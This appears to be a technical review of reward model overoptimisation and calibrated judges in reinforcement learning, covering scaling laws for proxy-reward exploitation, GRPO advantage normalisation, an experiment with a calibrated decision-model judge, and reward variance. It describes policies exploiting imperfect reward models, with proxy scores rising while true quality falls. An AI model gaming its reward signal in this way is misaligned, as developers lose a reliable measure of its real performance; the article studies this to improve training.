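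The small model's score kept rising, as it must under best-of-N whatever the scores measure, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, where α hardly changed with size, this put the peak later.

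Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes, and only one of them is a problem that calibration can solve. The first is that some high scores are lucky. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then a rise in the score brings a rise in the true reward of only

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

times as much. With equal variances, that is half. A calibrated score would already include this discount. But the discount only slows the gain in true reward and can't reverse it, so they attribute the fall to the second cause, which is that the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A recalibration map fitted on the original policy's answers contains no information about the new ones.

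A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, stopped the policy earlier but didn't improve the gold score at the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the same kind of curve also fits methods that train without a separate reward model.

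Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, s the standard deviation of the true reward, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

s √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

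Extra data has a surprisingly small effect because of the logarithm. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The rule also suggests that K should grow like the logarithm of M, so this 500-fold increase in data justifies roughly twice the divergence.

This upper bound is the same for noisy and noise-free labels, provided the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. For the smallest reward model trained on them, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain without noise and 95.1% when noise had changed a third of the labels. With noise, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well (95.4%), so those data support slow growth more than they support the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of existing responses, so they don't test whether the rule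 holds when a policy is trained.

### How the scale of confidence enters the update

Wang used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

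Two graders can rank four answers in the same order but score them differently. A cautious grader might give scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.45, while a confident one might give 0.99, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.5. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.112 for the cautious grader and 0.447 for the confident one.

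| Answer | Advantage, cautious | Advantage, confident | Divided, cautious | Divided, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.15 | +0.49 | +1.34 | +1.10 |
| Second | +0.05 | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.89 |
| Third | −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.89 |
| Fourth | −0.15 | −0.49 | −1.34 | −1.10 |

Without the division, the confident grader's rewards push the policy about three times as hard on the first answer as the cautious grader's do, and eight times as hard on the second. That is appropriate if the first two answers really have a 99% and a 90% chance of being correct. If the cautious grader's probabilities are right, the confident grader's rewards give this prompt far too much influence over the policy.

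The division removes the difference in overall size, since the squared advantages now add up to 4 for both graders, so only the relative spacing of scores within the group still matters. The cautious grader now pushes the first answer slightly harder than the confident one, because its first score is further from the rest relative to the spread of its scores.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation of their scores keeps only the sign of the difference. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 have the same effect as 0.99 and 0.01, so the grader's confidence has no influence.

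Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the effect of recalibration. If the reward is the log-odds, Platt scaling leaves the divided advantages unchanged. If the reward is the probability, recalibration still changes the spacing between advantages within a group, but it can't make the policy learn less from a group that the grader scores with low confidence.

The main drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it magnifies trivial differences, which is why Raj and colleagues avoided it. Suppose four equally good answers score 0.451, 0.450, 0.450 and 0.449. The first answer's advantage is 0.001 before the division and 1.41 after it, which is larger than the advantage of either grader's best answer in the table. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the update grows as the variance of the scores shrinks.

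In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a Bradley–Terry-style reward. The division made little difference in maths, where the reward was either 0 or 1 and had no noise.

Even with exact rewards, the division changes which prompts count most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups with 0/1 rewards, an improvement on a prompt that the policy solves with probability p is weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)). An improvement at p = 0.05 counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement at p = 0.5. The extra weight is risky if the judge is least reliable on hard problems.

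Multiplying all rewards on all prompts by the same constant probably matters much less. Gao and colleagues note that Adam, the usual optimiser, largely compensates for it. But they used no KL penalty in most runs, and when there is a penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving it.

### A calibrated judge tested as the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a calibrated judge can train a policy as well as the answer key can. Their judge is a "decision model" built by their employer, FuturixAI. It is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model with an extra trained layer that gives a probability for each option in a question, here "correct" and "incorrect", without writing any text. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options and applied Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other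 language models (although they give the number of labels as about a hundred in their summary) and kept it fixed during training.

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B as the policy for 100 steps on competition maths problems. Each step used 32 problems, with eight answers to each. They didn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so the update used the judge's confidence without rescaling it. Only the reward differed between runs. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, with four attempts at each.

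| Reward | Accuracy | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 85.2% | 837 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 72.8% | 85.8% | 863 |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% | 88.4% | 856 |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% | 88.4% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 1,049 |

The decision model raised accuracy by 4.65 points, about as much as the answer key did, although it had no access to the reference answers. The random reward's gain of 0.65 points was not significant. This control matters because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at maths even with random rewards.

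The token-probability judge used the same Qwen3.8 model, prompt, averaging and recalibration procedure as the decision model, but its confidence came from the probabilities of the option letters. On the 25,600 answers that each policy wrote during training, its ECE was 0.141, against 0.074 for the decision model. The policy trained with it still reached 75.5%, which was 1.3 points below the policy trained with the decision model. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and Agnihotri and Kapoor call the comparison unresolved. Halfway through training, the policy with the worse-calibrated judge was slightly ahead, at 74.8% against 73.9%.

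So halving the calibration error did not demonstrably produce a better policy. Even a clear difference would not have shown that calibration was the cause, because the decision model also ranked answers better. Its AUROC was 0.956, against 0.943 for the token-probability judge. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the decision model ranked it first 59% of the time, against 52% for the token-probability judge. A cleaner test would train two policies with the same judge, one using its original probabilities and the other using recalibrated ones, because recalibration would leave the judge's ranking of answers unchanged.

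There is also good reason to expect a small effect. Both judges scored answers too low on average, the decision model by 0.04 to 0.06 and the token-probability judge by 0.09 to 0.13. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any shortfall shared by all answers to a problem. A shared shortfall still counts towards the ECE, and the token-probability judge's average shortfall could account for most of the 0.141. That judge undervalued correct answers in particular, which weakens the signal, but this matters only in groups with both right and wrong answers. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong.

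Unlike in Wang's experiment, neither judge's scores drifted away from the truth. The decision model's average reward stayed below the policy's actual accuracy throughout. The answers got longer, but they also did when the answer key supplied the reward. The difference from Wang's result may be due to better discrimination (the best of Wang's judges had an AUROC of 0.885), but the problems and training settings also differed. The run may also have been too short for drift to appear, since Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge took roughly 90 to 190 steps, depending on the policy, to reach half its maximum possible exploitability.

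### Where the calibration broke down

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it could solve in at most three of eight attempts. The decision model was now overconfident. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct.

The Platt scaling probably caused much of this miscalibration, since it tends to transfer badly when the rate of correct answers changes. It was fitted on data in which 36% of answers were correct. The policy was right more often than that on the full training set, where the judge was underconfident, and less often on the hard problems, where the judge was overconfident. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the scaling on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That should help at the start, but the rate of correct answers will change again as the policy learns.

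On these problems the decision model also gave partial credit. It estimated which step of a solution contained the first error, and the reward was

r + 0.5(1 − r)g

where r is the probability that the final answer is correct and g is the expected share of steps before the first error. Unlike the answer key, partial credit still distinguishes between answers when all eight are wrong. The flagged steps do seem to contain real errors. When the policy restarted failed solutions from just before the flagged step, it succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted from just after. For randomly chosen steps, the position made no difference.

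Even so, the policy reached only 74.1% on MATH500 with this reward, against 75.3% with the answer key alone. Combining the answer key with partial credit gave 75.7%. With one run for each reward, none of these differences is significant.

The study used only one small policy and a judge about 16 times its size. It covered only maths problems with checkable answers, where a developer could usually have used the answer key instead. The decision model did worse in some other areas. On coding tasks, only 74% of the answers to which it gave a raw probability above 0.9 were correct, and Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the model can't run the code. They were also testing their own company's product, although the model is public, so others can repeat the experiment.

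### Rewards that barely differ

A judge can be accurate and still be a poor teacher if it gives all of a policy's answers nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to improve a policy by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance here measures how much rewards differ among the policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If it is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers.

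The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with the ArmoRM reward model as the ground truth. One reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, which kept its ranking perfect but reduced its variance to 0.11. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first epoch or two, some of these inaccurate reward models worked better than the ground truth. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with them and could fall.

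After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance. Razin and colleagues first put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would otherwise multiply the variance by 100 without adding information.

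This might seem to favour overconfident judges, since extreme scores have a higher variance. But for a calibrated judge, variance has a stricter meaning. If r is its probability that an answer is correct, then

Var(correct) = Var(r) + average of r(1 − r)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and a calibrated judge gives half of them 0.96 and the other half 0.54. The variance of "correct" is 0.188, and the judge's scores account for 0.044 of it. A calibrated judge can account for more only by better separating right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every answer 0.75, its scores have zero variance and the policy learns nothing from them.

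An uncalibrated judge's rewards can have high variance without containing any information about output quality. The random reward in Agnihotri and Kapoor's control had a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a reward between 0 and 1, and the policy learned nothing measurable from it.

Low reward variance may help explain the slow progress on hard problems. With partial credit included, right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. This gap of 0.32 is about a third of the answer key's gap of 1, so the variance due to the difference between right and wrong answers was about a tenth as large. After 25 steps, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, almost the same as at the start, while the policy trained with the answer key had reached 75.0%.
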